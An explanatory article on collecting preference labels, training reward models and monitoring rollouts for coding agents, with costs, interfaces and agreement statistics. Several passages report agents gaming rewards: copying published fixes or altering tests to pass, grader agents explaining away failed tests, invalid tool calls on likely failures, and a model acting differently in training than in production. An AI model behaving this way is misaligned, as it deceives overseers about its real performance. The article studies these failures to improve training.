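# Collecting preference labels, training reward models and monitoring rollouts for language-model agents

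## How preference labels, reward models and agent rollouts fit together

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model using a score learned from human judgements. Developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a rule for it. For a language model, people compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each response a score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

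Developers now apply the method, and several related ones, to agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps, use tools such as a file editor or a command line, and read what each tool returns. An agent changes its environment as well as producing text, so whoever builds the training pipeline has to decide what people will label, what will earn reward and what to monitor.

The method started with simple agents. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models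 to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the approach to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow written instructions. Their labellers preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

### Once round the loop

The loop starts with prompts, ideally ones that resemble what users will later ask. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of theirs from requests customers had typed into earlier versions of the model. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate hired labellers' answers to about 13,000 prompts. This gave them a starting *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next output given the context so far. In RLHF the policy is the language model with its current weights, so every update produces a slightly different policy.

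The policy then generated several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking saves labour because K ranked responses contain K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Four responses give six pairs, and nine give 36. The reward model was trained on these pairs with a loss that pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the rejected one.

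Labellers took no part in the reinforcement-learning stage. The policy answered prompts from an unlabelled set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and the algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. That score is the *reward*, the quantity that training increases. The team subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a policy trained hard enough to raise its score will find answers that score well without being good.

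After deploying a policy, developers may collect new comparisons of its outputs and train a new reward model, and they may also learn from the people who use the product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a fast way of learning from users at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor gathers users' reactions to the current version of Composer, its coding model, converts them into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours.

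Users seldom say clearly whether an agent's work was good. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, used a language model to annotate 535,737 rounds of conversation between software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' messages were neutral about the assistant's last piece of work, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Feedback from deployment is therefore good for locating failures but poor for ranking two acceptable answers, which is what paid annotators do when they compare responses.

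### A coding agent with a bug to fix

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide to testing agents, gives the example of a coding agent that has to fix a web application where users can log in with an empty password. The agent receives the repository and a short bug report. The example is small enough to show every part of the pipeline.

A *rollout* is one attempt at the task. The agent searches the code, opens the authentication files, edits one, runs some tests, perhaps edits again, and stops. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of observations, reasoning, actions and tool results from that attempt. (Anthropic calls the attempt a "trial" and the record a "transcript".) The *harness* is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and manages how much of the history it sees. A *grader* is anything that scores the rollout, such as a test suite,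 a reward model or a *judge*, which is a language model prompted to assess the work.

Developers can produce such tasks in bulk from the history of open-source projects. The Qwen Team starts from a pull request, a code change that a project's maintainers have reviewed and merged, and separates the repair from the tests that came with it. The pipeline restores the repository to its faulty state and keeps the task only if the tests fail there and pass once the repair is applied. This check catches broken tests but not unfair ones. Some of the resulting tasks had instructions that referred to private Slack discussions, or tests that required a typo from the original code.

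For the login bug, the work divides as follows.

| Activity | What it covers | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| People label | Two rollouts on the same bug: which repair an engineer would rather accept, and why | Training the reward model; checking the other graders |
| Graders score | Whether the application now rejects empty passwords, whether older tests still pass, how clean the code is | The reward |
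| The harness logs | Commands, files opened and edited, network access, operations on the version history, the final patch | Reconstructing what happened |
| Monitors check | Whether the agent altered the tests or looked up the published repair, and how often this happens across the run | Correcting the reward; stopping a bad run |

### What changes when the model acts

InstructGPT's training environment presented a prompt, took one response, returned a reward and ended the episode. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, lists this as one of the main departures from ordinary reinforcement learning: the response does not affect what the model sees next. For an agent it does. In the notation of the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), an agent with task x takes actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and receives tool responses y₁,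 y₂ and so on. The policy chooses each action from

π(aₜ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁),

so that an early misreading of the code stays in the agent's view and colours everything after it. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time, and could never recover from a slip, would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Real agents do recover, often by running a test and reading the error, but a single reward at the end gives no hint of which steps lost the task and which rescued it.

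Cursor's team trains Composer 2 with a final reward that applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries it makes of its own progress when a task outgrows its context window. A useless detour in a successful rollout therefore gets the same credit as the edit that fixed the bug. The team accepts this imprecision and compensates partly by sampling a group of rollouts for each problem and learning from the differences between them, and partly with a penalty that grows with the effort a rollout uses.

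Tools and environments also break, which can make a capable agent look weak. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…" and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the company fixed these faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Faults can also inflate scores. In some internal tests, the model gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Such faults make evaluation results wrong, but they do more harm in training because the policy learns from them.

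The hardest change to deal with is that a good result may not show how the agent reached it. A test suite checks only the repaired repository. If the agent found the maintainers' own repair online and copied it, the login page works and the tests pass. *The Verification Horizon* compares a model trained on test results alone with one trained with a monitor that penalised suspicious information-gathering, using three benchmarks of real software faults. On average, the first model passed the tests without triggering the monitor in 40.22% of rollouts and passed while triggering it in 28.57%. For the second model, the figures were 60.53% and 0.56%.

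Adding each pair gives a raw pass rate of about 69% for the first model and 61% for the second. Anyone who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model that cheated more. However, the comparison identifies cheating with the same monitor that the second model was trained against, so it counts any shortcut the monitor misses as honest work.

### Tests, rubrics and judges beside human preferences

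In the login example, little of the reward has to come from a model of human preferences. When a program can check the result, developers use that check as the reward, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These checks take few resources to run and are repeatable, but a pass can become weaker evidence of good work as training goes on. In the Qwen Team's run without a monitor, the pass rate stayed high while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts. Developers still use preferences for qualities that no test captures. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes rewards for correctness, brevity and sound engineering, additional rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and abandoning it.

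Rubrics and judges fall between tests and preferences. A rubric breaks quality into separate items, such as whether a form on a web page submits and whether the layout holds together, and a judge marks each one. The Qwen Team uses rubrics for web pages, where the page can look wrong even when the code runs without error. For whole programs written from a description, it uses an agent to inspect the code, write tests and report a score. This agent also needed supervision, because early versions graded code without running it, repaired bugs before grading them, or explained away failed tests.

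Human labels are still needed to check whether any of these graders can be trusted. The same team built a judge to filter out bad bug-fix tasks and compared it with human annotations. The judge's best F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 95% for deciding whether the instruction was clear. Its best score for deciding whether the tests matched the instruction was 81%, and it needed worked examples and the correct fix to reach that.

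In a second comparison, on web pages, the rubric judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human annotators did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but agreed with them on only 34% to 41% of individual head-to-head comparisons. Developers can use such a judge to decide which of two models is better overall. In reinforcement learning, however, the judge has to compare individual rollouts, so errors that cancelled out in the ranking go straight into the reward. Developers who replace human labellers with a judge therefore still need human labels on single rollouts of the kind the judge will score.

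### Three distributions

A distribution, here, is a population of trajectories together with how often each kind occurs. Three of them matter in this process: the responses that people labelled, the rollouts that the policy produces during training, and the work that the agent does in deployment. They begin to separate as soon as training starts. Lambert gives the probability of a trajectory τ as

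p(τ) = ρ(s₀) ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where ρ(s₀) is the chance of a given starting situation, π is the policy, and the last factor is the environment's reaction to each action. Training changes π on purpose. Moving from a sandbox to a customer's computer changes the other two.

The gap between labelled responses and training rollouts appeared in early work. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true goal, because the policy soon moved into situations that nobody had judged. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting labels throughout training avoided this. Even so, most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models trained only to imitate demonstrations, and only some came from policies being trained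 with reinforcement learning. In the login example, engineers may have compared a few thousand repairs by last month's model, none of which changed the test files. The reward model's training data would then include no judgments of repairs that change those files.

The tasks in training rollouts differ from those in deployment. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares public benchmarks drawn from pull requests with one that Cursor built from its engineers' real sessions with coding agents. The real tasks were larger and their instructions vaguer. The median real task changed 181 lines of code and had a 390-character description, compared with 7 to 10 lines and 1,185 to 3,055 characters in two widely used public sets. Cursor trains in the same harness that its product uses, which removes one source of difference, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the user is much harder to simulate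 than the computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor also says that the model can sometimes tell whether its environment is real, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

Learning directly from deployment brings these two distributions together, but the labelled data can still omit some examples. Cursor's pipeline at first discarded any example in which Composer had issued an invalid tool call. Invalid calls therefore never earned a negative reward, and Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by putting those examples back into the data as negative examples.

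## Planning and buying preference labels

Cursor left Composer's invalid tool calls out of its data, so they went uncorrected. A team that buys preference labels decides what to leave out when it chooses the prompts, chooses the models that answer them, and words the question, all before it hires labellers.

### Prompts and responses

Some comparisons do not need a human. In the login example, a test can show that a repair that rejects an empty password is better than one that still accepts it. Lambert describes building preference pairs automatically in this way, either by pairing a correct answer to a mathematics problem with a wrong one, or by sampling a response with and without an instruction that a program can check. Paid judgement is better spent on comparing two repairs that both pass the tests when an engineer would still prefer one.

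*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open set of 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected using prompts from real use. NVIDIA took general and science prompts from one public collection of chatbot conversations, sampling by topic and complexity, and code and multilingual prompts from another, sampling by language. The languages kept roughly the shares they had in the source, so Python accounts for 38% of the code prompts and Chinese for 30% of the multilingual ones. Annotators were told to skip any prompt that required internet access or files on a computer. The set therefore covers questions about code but not agents working in a repository, so agent developers can reuse NVIDIA's procedure more easily than its labels.

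The next choice is the source of the responses people compare. *On-policy* responses come from the current policy or a closely related model. Lambert gives the example of sampling from the checkpoint where the next stage of training will start. This makes the labelled responses more similar to the training rollouts.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports a test in which pairs of the policy's own responses made a better training set for a reward model than pairs from a much stronger model. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, and the stronger model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled both sets. After reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on its own responses, the policy had a win rate of 26.8% and scored 0.304 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. With the other reward model, it had a win rate of 22.4% and scored 0.280.

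In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning on one policy with 17 different reward models. Results fell sharply when the reward model started from a different base model than the policy or had learned from a different mix of prompts. Lambert cites this work in support of on-policy labels, but it did not isolate the effect of where the labelled responses came from. NVIDIA's responses came from 17 models, none from Meta's Llama family. Yet a reward model built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and trained on the English labels raised that same model's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. A shared base model may make up for a good deal of mismatch between the labelled responses and the policy's own.

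On-policy data can be a worse choice than existing data for a weak policy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On-policy pairs raised Llama-3's win rate by 9.5 points, against 3.1 for pairs from an existing dataset. Zephyr, which started much lower, gained 5.6 points from on-policy pairs and 12.7 from existing ones. After one round of training on existing pairs, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from on-policy pairs and only 3.0 from more existing ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a policy first needs diverse responses and later needs good ones. Their labels came from a model, and DPO uses pairs differently from a reward model, so the best time to switch may differ in a human-labelled project, but it is still reasonable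 to plan for diverse responses first and good ones later.

Labelling inside the training loop slows training, which has to keep stopping for a judge. As a compromise, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating a batch from a recent checkpoint before training starts or resumes, and mixing it with older data. A buyer can then schedule each new batch to follow a large change in the policy.

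### The form of the question

| Format | What it gains | What it loses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Quick, and matches the way reward models usually learn | How much better the winner is | Forced, unless there is a tie button |
| 5-point comparison | Strength of preference | People differ in how readily they use the extremes | The middle point |
| 8-point comparison | Finer strength, and always a direction | Records a direction even where the annotator has none | Impossible |
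| Absolute rating, such as 1 to 5 | Shows when both responses are bad | Standards vary between people and drift over time | Equal scores, which yield no pair |
| Rubric item | Shows which point people disagree about | Any fault that nobody listed | Equal totals |
| Written reason | Shows what swayed the annotator | Time, both to write and to read | Can explain one |

Lambert reports that teams commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. In its early work, Anthropic collected answers on an 8-point scale, then reduced each one to a binary choice for training. A finer scale is worth paying for only if someone uses the added detail, for example to set aside weak preferences.

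The treatment of ties can change what the reward model learns. NVIDIA offered six degrees of preference and no tie, and told annotators who found two responses equal to slightly prefer the shorter one. Reward models usually assume that response A beats response B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are their scores. If annotators with no preference choose at random, they split evenly and the fitted scores come out equal. If 90% of them follow a rule to choose the shorter response, the fitted gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the reward model has learned to pay for brevity. In NVIDIA's case other influences on length were stronger. Its English reward model picked the right response 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer.

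Malik and colleagues test how reward models handle equally good answers, using questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model scores the seven correct answers about equally and puts all of them above any wrong one. Training only on pairs with a winner gives the model no direct examples of equally good answers. Some NVIDIA comparisons averaged out to a tie, but Wang and colleagues left these out of reward-model training, though they published them.

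Forcing annotators to choose can also hide that they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotation responses often represent no real preference, and that datasets should help users tell such cases from real disagreement. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot tell" are an easy first step, although some annotators will use them to avoid hard comparisons.

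NVIDIA's annotators could also answer that neither response was valid, and the team dropped every comparison in which at least one annotator did so. This removes pairs in which both responses are bad, but it also leaves fewer of the hard prompts on which current models fail. Lambert points out that a preferred response only needs to be better than the other one, and that models can learn from well-labelled pairs in which both are wrong. An agent team may want to keep these pairs and mark them as having no valid response.

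Asking annotators two kinds of question separates minimum standards from taste. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes an interface where annotators first score each response alone for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the responses side by side. For the login bug, an engineer would first record whether each repair rejects empty passwords and leaves the tests unchanged, then choose which one to merge.

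A rubric goes further than this. In one example that Lambert reproduces, the rubric for a request about museum exhibits has hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts, and softer principles, such as clear organisation. One set of instructions for writing rubrics for science questions calls for 7 to 20 items per question. Developers mostly have language models write and apply the items.

NVIDIA asked annotators to give a reason of 10 to 50 words with each preference. About half of the reasons used words related to correctness, about half used words related to coherence, and 31% used words related to length or detail. If a team's annotators write mostly about length, the team can correct its guidelines before buying more labels.

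Ranking several responses at once yields more preference pairs than comparing two, but the annotator has to read them all. *onPanda* (2026) compares ranking with direct correction of a model's output in a small trial with three annotators and 21 prompts. The mean time for ranking was far above the median, because four long responses to a hard prompt took so long to review, and sometimes none of the four was usable. Showing two responses at a time is the safer default for long agent outputs.

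### Interface and guidelines

Lambert calls interface design more an art than a science because few people have studied how small changes affect judgements. For example, users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it answers too fast. Showing both finished responses at once hides how long each took. If annotators tend to favour one side, shuffling the order of the responses keeps that habit from benefiting one model. NVIDIA's annotators gave an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so as a group they hardly favoured either side.

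On-screen aids save annotators effort but can influence their answers. The search-engine interface shows annotators reference notes and the policy's own analysis of what the user wanted before they judge the policy's work. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of what agents should disclose, describes a more careful order. Annotators read the guidelines and one practice example, then submit a preference and a written explanation. They then see an AI-written list of what each response contains, with no verdict on the responses. A team that kept both the first answer and any revision could measure how often annotators change their answers after seeing the aid.

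Annotators need guidelines that tell them which good qualities matter more when they conflict. NVIDIA told its annotators to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and to consider length and complexity only when all else was equal. In one of its worked examples, an answer that gives the right winner of a football tournament but the wrong date and city beats one that gives the right date and city but the wrong winner. For the login bug, annotators would need to know whether a clumsy fix that closes every route to an empty password beats a tidy one that fixes only the login form.

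A reward model can learn to favour whatever the annotation guidelines emphasise. NVIDIA told its code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained on those labels alone scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts, while one trained on all the English labels scored 66.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect the attention to style explains the low score.

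All of these rules depend on what annotators are being asked to do and who is qualified to do it, a question Coyne (2026) raises in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. An engineer hired to apply the company's standards needs a detailed rulebook, while one hired for independent expertise needs room to depart from it. People consulted on behalf of users need to resemble those users. If the guidelines don't specify the annotators' role, the labels will be a mixture of all three.

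Whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers is also unsettled. The writer knows what the request meant, which helps when a bug report is vague. But the writer may also reward a model for agreeing with a mistaken premise, a concern Lambert credits to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Separating the roles makes live conversations impractical, because the writer has to pick a response before the exchange can continue. NVIDIA avoided this problem by using existing conversations and having people judge only the last turn. For coding agents, the writer can state in advance what would count as success, and a second engineer can compare the answers.

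### Staff, contracts and weekly batches

A company's own engineers know the code and can resolve an unclear guideline in a short conversation, but their time is limited. Vendors can supply many more people. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions labeled NVIDIA's data, while InstructGPT used about 40 contractors. Scale AI supplied NVIDIA's annotators for general, science and code prompts, and the translation company Translated supplied those for other languages. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators work experience in software engineering.

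Annotators from different vendors may also use the rating scale differently. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one response "better", while Translated's tended to choose "slightly better" or a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts Translated labelled were easier because they came from an older collection. But Scale AI's annotators still made firm judgements on the code prompts, which came from the same collection, and this suggests that the difference comes from the vendor. A team that changes vendors partway through should therefore have both label the same sample first.

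Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that good vendors are short of people and favour large budgets and famous customers. They often discount the first batches. Some vendors delivered what they had agreed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. Buyers have to book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and cannot simply postpone the work when the model is late.

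Lambert's example is a contract of about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, while the buyer and vendor narrow the goals and the method, so the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. A buyer without a working training pipeline may never see that improvement, and may spend the last weeks collecting comparisons from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

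At $10 a judgement, $500,000 buys 50,000 judgements, or about 16,700 comparisons if three people judge each one. If the team discards the first two of six equal batches, about 11,100 comparisons remain, at an effective price of about $45 each. A small paid pilot that the buyer's engineers also label can expose ambiguous guidelines before weekly deliveries begin. Ideally, the team also runs the pilot data through the whole training pipeline, since data in the wrong format can go stale while engineers adapt it.

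Large developers have long bought preference labels in repeated rounds. Lambert cites the 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Between rounds, the buyer can correct the labeling guidelines and start collecting comparisons of outputs from a newer policy.

### Pay, time pressure and disturbing material

Paying annotators per item rewards speed, and the quickest way to compare two long responses is to judge them by their openings or their length. *PrivacyAlign* limits each assignment to six items, records the time taken and removes clearly rushed work. Time limits need care when annotators are labeling agents' work, because a conscientious engineer comparing two code repairs may need to run both.

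Wang and colleagues describe their vendors' terms for annotators. Scale AI sets pay by skill, project and local living costs, and runs an anonymous hotline. Translated's active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage and can appeal against bad reviews, and the company limits new sign-ups to prevent excessive competition and overwork. Such terms have good ethical reasons behind them and plausibly help to retain experienced annotators. However, the study did not compare labels bought at different rates of pay, and Wang and colleagues attribute the consistency of their labels to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering.

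Violent or hateful material can harm the people who read it, and distressed annotators are likely to skim. NVIDIA filtered out potentially unsafe content before annotation and told annotators to skip any that remained, along with requests for medical, legal or financial advice. This protects annotators but leaves out material for which a safety team needs labels. A project that needs those labels should recruit annotators who volunteer knowing what they will see, give them shorter sessions, and let them skip items without losing pay.

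### Human labels and AI labels

Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of an AI label at less than a cent. The 50,000 judgements in the calculation above would cost less than $500 if a model made them. At that price, a team can label every prompt it has and relabel them all when the guidelines change.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but much bias. The rule understates human bias, since people also favour flattery and longer responses. But different annotators make partly different mistakes, which averaging reduces, whereas a single model repeats its mistakes across the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled several earlier datasets, prefers its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it.

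In *Chasing the Tail*, a reward model probably inherited its labeller's bias. GPT-4.1 both labelled the training pairs and judged the wins. When the reward model learned from Gemini's responses as well as the policy's own, the final win rate rose from 26.8% to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score stayed at 0.30. The paper attributes this to the reward model picking up superficial features that appeal to a judge like GPT-4.1.

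*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes earlier work by Tao and Li, who trained a weak model on labelled preferences and had it label the remaining data for a stronger model. The results sometimes matched or beat those from human supervision. The method still needs an initial labelled set, which commonly comes from human-annotated datasets.

Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human labels later. Some research supports having people label the hard cases and a model label the rest. For a coding agent, the hard cases would include repairs that depend on private knowledge of the code base. Buyers of human labels should also make sure that people produce them, because an annotator who pastes the task into a chatbot passes on the model's bias while the buyer pays the human rate. NVIDIA banned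 AI tools for its annotators, and both of its vendors took steps to enforce the ban.

### What to store with each label

Each stored field should let a team make a correction later. *PrivacyAlign*, for example, removes every annotation by a person whose work proves poor, which requires an annotator code on each label. The record should keep the annotator's original answer, because the team can convert a scale rating to a binary choice later but cannot recover the rating from the choice. For an agent, the two response fields can link to the full rollout logs.

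| Field | Example for the login bug | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Bug report and repository version | Reproducing the task |
| Responses A and B | Two patches, with links to their rollouts | Relabelling; training a new reward model |
| Model versions | A: checkpoint 1400; B: checkpoint 1450 | Finding labels that are no longer on-policy |
| Display order | B on the left | Measuring preference for one side |
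| Answer and reason | "A slightly better: also blocks the password-reset route" | Changing how the team treats ties and weak preferences |
| Annotator code | E-017, with the name stored elsewhere | Removing or reviewing one person's work |
| Guideline version | 1.3 | Separating labels made under different rules |
| Time taken | 11 min 40 s | Finding rushed work; estimating cost |

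## Checking whether the labels can be trusted

A record of who labelled what, and when, lets a team test the labels before training on them. The usual first step is to give two annotators the same pairs and measure how often they choose the same response, which is called the *raw agreement*. It overstates reliability, because two people choosing at random would still agree on about half the pairs.

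*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each annotator picks each option. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Suppose two engineers compare the same 200 pairs of code repairs. They agree on 150 of them (75%), and each picks repair A 60% of the time. By chance, both would pick A on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and B on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 52%. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.48. With only 200 pairs, that figure could be off by about 0.13 in either direction, so a fall from 0.48 to 0.42 the following week is weak evidence that agreement has dropped.

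Kappa matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. If two engineers each mark 90% of repairs as safe, they will agree on 82% of them by chance.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computing students labelled 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset, with two students assigned to each pair. They could choose A, B or neither. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs (kappa 0.40) and chose opposite responses on 19%. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so stricter guidelines would probably have raised agreement. The same students also rated each response separately from 1 to 5. Agreement between students was about the same for preferences derived from those ratings (kappa 0.38), which counts against the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings.

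### What extra labels buy

Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator misses it 15% of the time, independently of the others. Two annotators would then agree 74.5% of the time, either because both are right (0.85² = 72.25%) or because both are wrong (0.15² = 2.25%). The two engineers' 75% agreement is therefore about what one would expect if each had this error rate.

A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them err:

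3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 6.1%.

With five annotators, the figure falls to 2.7%. A team can get the three-person result with fewer labels by asking for a third only when the first two differ. This takes 2.26 labels per pair on average, so the 50,000 judgements in the earlier budget would cover about 22,200 pairs instead of 16,700.

Labeling each pair once would cover all 50,000 pairs, with about 7,500 errors. That may still be the better choice for training, where random errors partly cancel out. Test sets need the cleaner labels, because errors in them limit the measured accuracy of even a perfect reward model.

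The arithmetic no longer holds when the same pairs mislead most annotators. Suppose that in 10% of pairs the wrong response is so long and confident that 80% of annotators choose it, and that annotators err on 7.8% of the rest. The average error rate is still 15%. Two annotators now agree on 84% of pairs, yet a majority of three is wrong on 10.5%. Agreement has risen while the majority labels have become less accurate, and adding annotators would make the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading pairs.

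Showing annotators the same AI suggestion also makes their errors less independent. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Suggestions from a language model made annotators more confident and shifted their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster. Grading the model against those labels raised its F1 score by as much as 0.56 on some categories.

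### Checking annotators without an answer key

Preference labels can't be checked against a correct answer the way image labels can, where an inspector can see that an annotator has labelled a dog as a cat. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this makes annotators hard to assess. Careful people can prefer different responses, so an unusual label need not be a mistake. A company also can't judge annotators by the model it trains, because it pools each annotator's labels with everyone else's and often with AI-generated data.

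In a simple model, an annotator considers the pair properly with probability η and otherwise chooses at random. The company wants to estimate η, and the usual method is to have an expert label some of the same pairs.

Checking annotators' labels against an expert's works badly on close calls. If 70% of careful people would choose A on any given pair, a careful annotator and a careful expert agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees with the expert 56.4% of the time. It would take nearly 6,000 expert labels to tell the two annotators apart with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the guesser.

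Real datasets contain some clear pairs, which make an audit easier, but Liu and colleagues calculate that even in the best case it needs between 100 and 500 labels per annotator on three of the four datasets they examined. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would be redoing a large part of that work.

They propose showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether they give the same answer. The expected agreement is

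½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ is the chance that an annotator who is paying attention still answers at random. If δ is 0.1, the careful annotator repeats the same choice 95% of the time and the one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs 86% of the time. About 50 repeats would separate them as reliably as the 6,000 expert labels.

This advantage depends on δ being small, which is doubtful for close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Preferences that people had marked as slight were so unstable that the researchers left them out when testing models. A company that scores annotators on repeated close pairs may therefore penalise careful people for having weak preferences. It is fairer to repeat pairs that most annotators find clear,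 or to compare annotators on the same repeats.

Consistency checks also fail to catch annotators who follow a lazy rule. Someone who always chooses the longer response will give the same answer every time, and so will someone who always clicks on the left, unless the interface swaps the two responses the second time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study that swapped them, in a task where people rated how similar two responses were. Annotators gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 repeats. They also gave the top score in 46 of 48 judgements of identical pairs. This suggests that people who are clearly paying attention can still change their minds.

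Having annotators label some items twice is fairly cheap. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. At $10 a judgement, repeating 5% of 50,000 items would cost $25,000. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per annotator enough. That many will catch someone who answers at random but not someone who guesses on a fifth of the items.

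### Gold questions and bonuses

A *gold question* is an item whose answer the company already knows, mixed in with the ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as *How Humans Help LLMs*, argues that gold questions should have nearly certain answers and look like every other item. To find candidates, the researchers score all the pairs with an existing reward model and keep those on which it is most confident. Experts can then remove any doubtful ones. Among the tenth of pairs on which the reward model was most confident, its choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time in most of the six preference datasets.

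In a test of this, 90 annotators each chose the safer response in nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, and answering both correctly earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The gold questions looked like the rest for 45 annotators, while the other 45 saw the same two questions with an instruction to select a particular response.

| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
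|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better. But with 45 people in each group and seven scored answers per person, the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. The other seven pairs also had clear answers, so the experiment does not show who judges close pairs well. The case for disguise rests more on common sense than on this result, because annotators can spot an instruction without reading the responses. They can also learn to recognise a small set of gold questions, and the paper recommends between a few tens and a hundred.

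The experiment offered everyone the bonus, so it could not show whether bonuses improve work. *How Humans Help LLMs* uses a mathematical model of pay to show that, under an all-or-nothing bonus, annotators who are well above the pass mark can make less effort and still expect the bonus, so their effort falls towards the level needed to pass. Pay that rises with each check passed rewards extra care however well an annotator is already doing.

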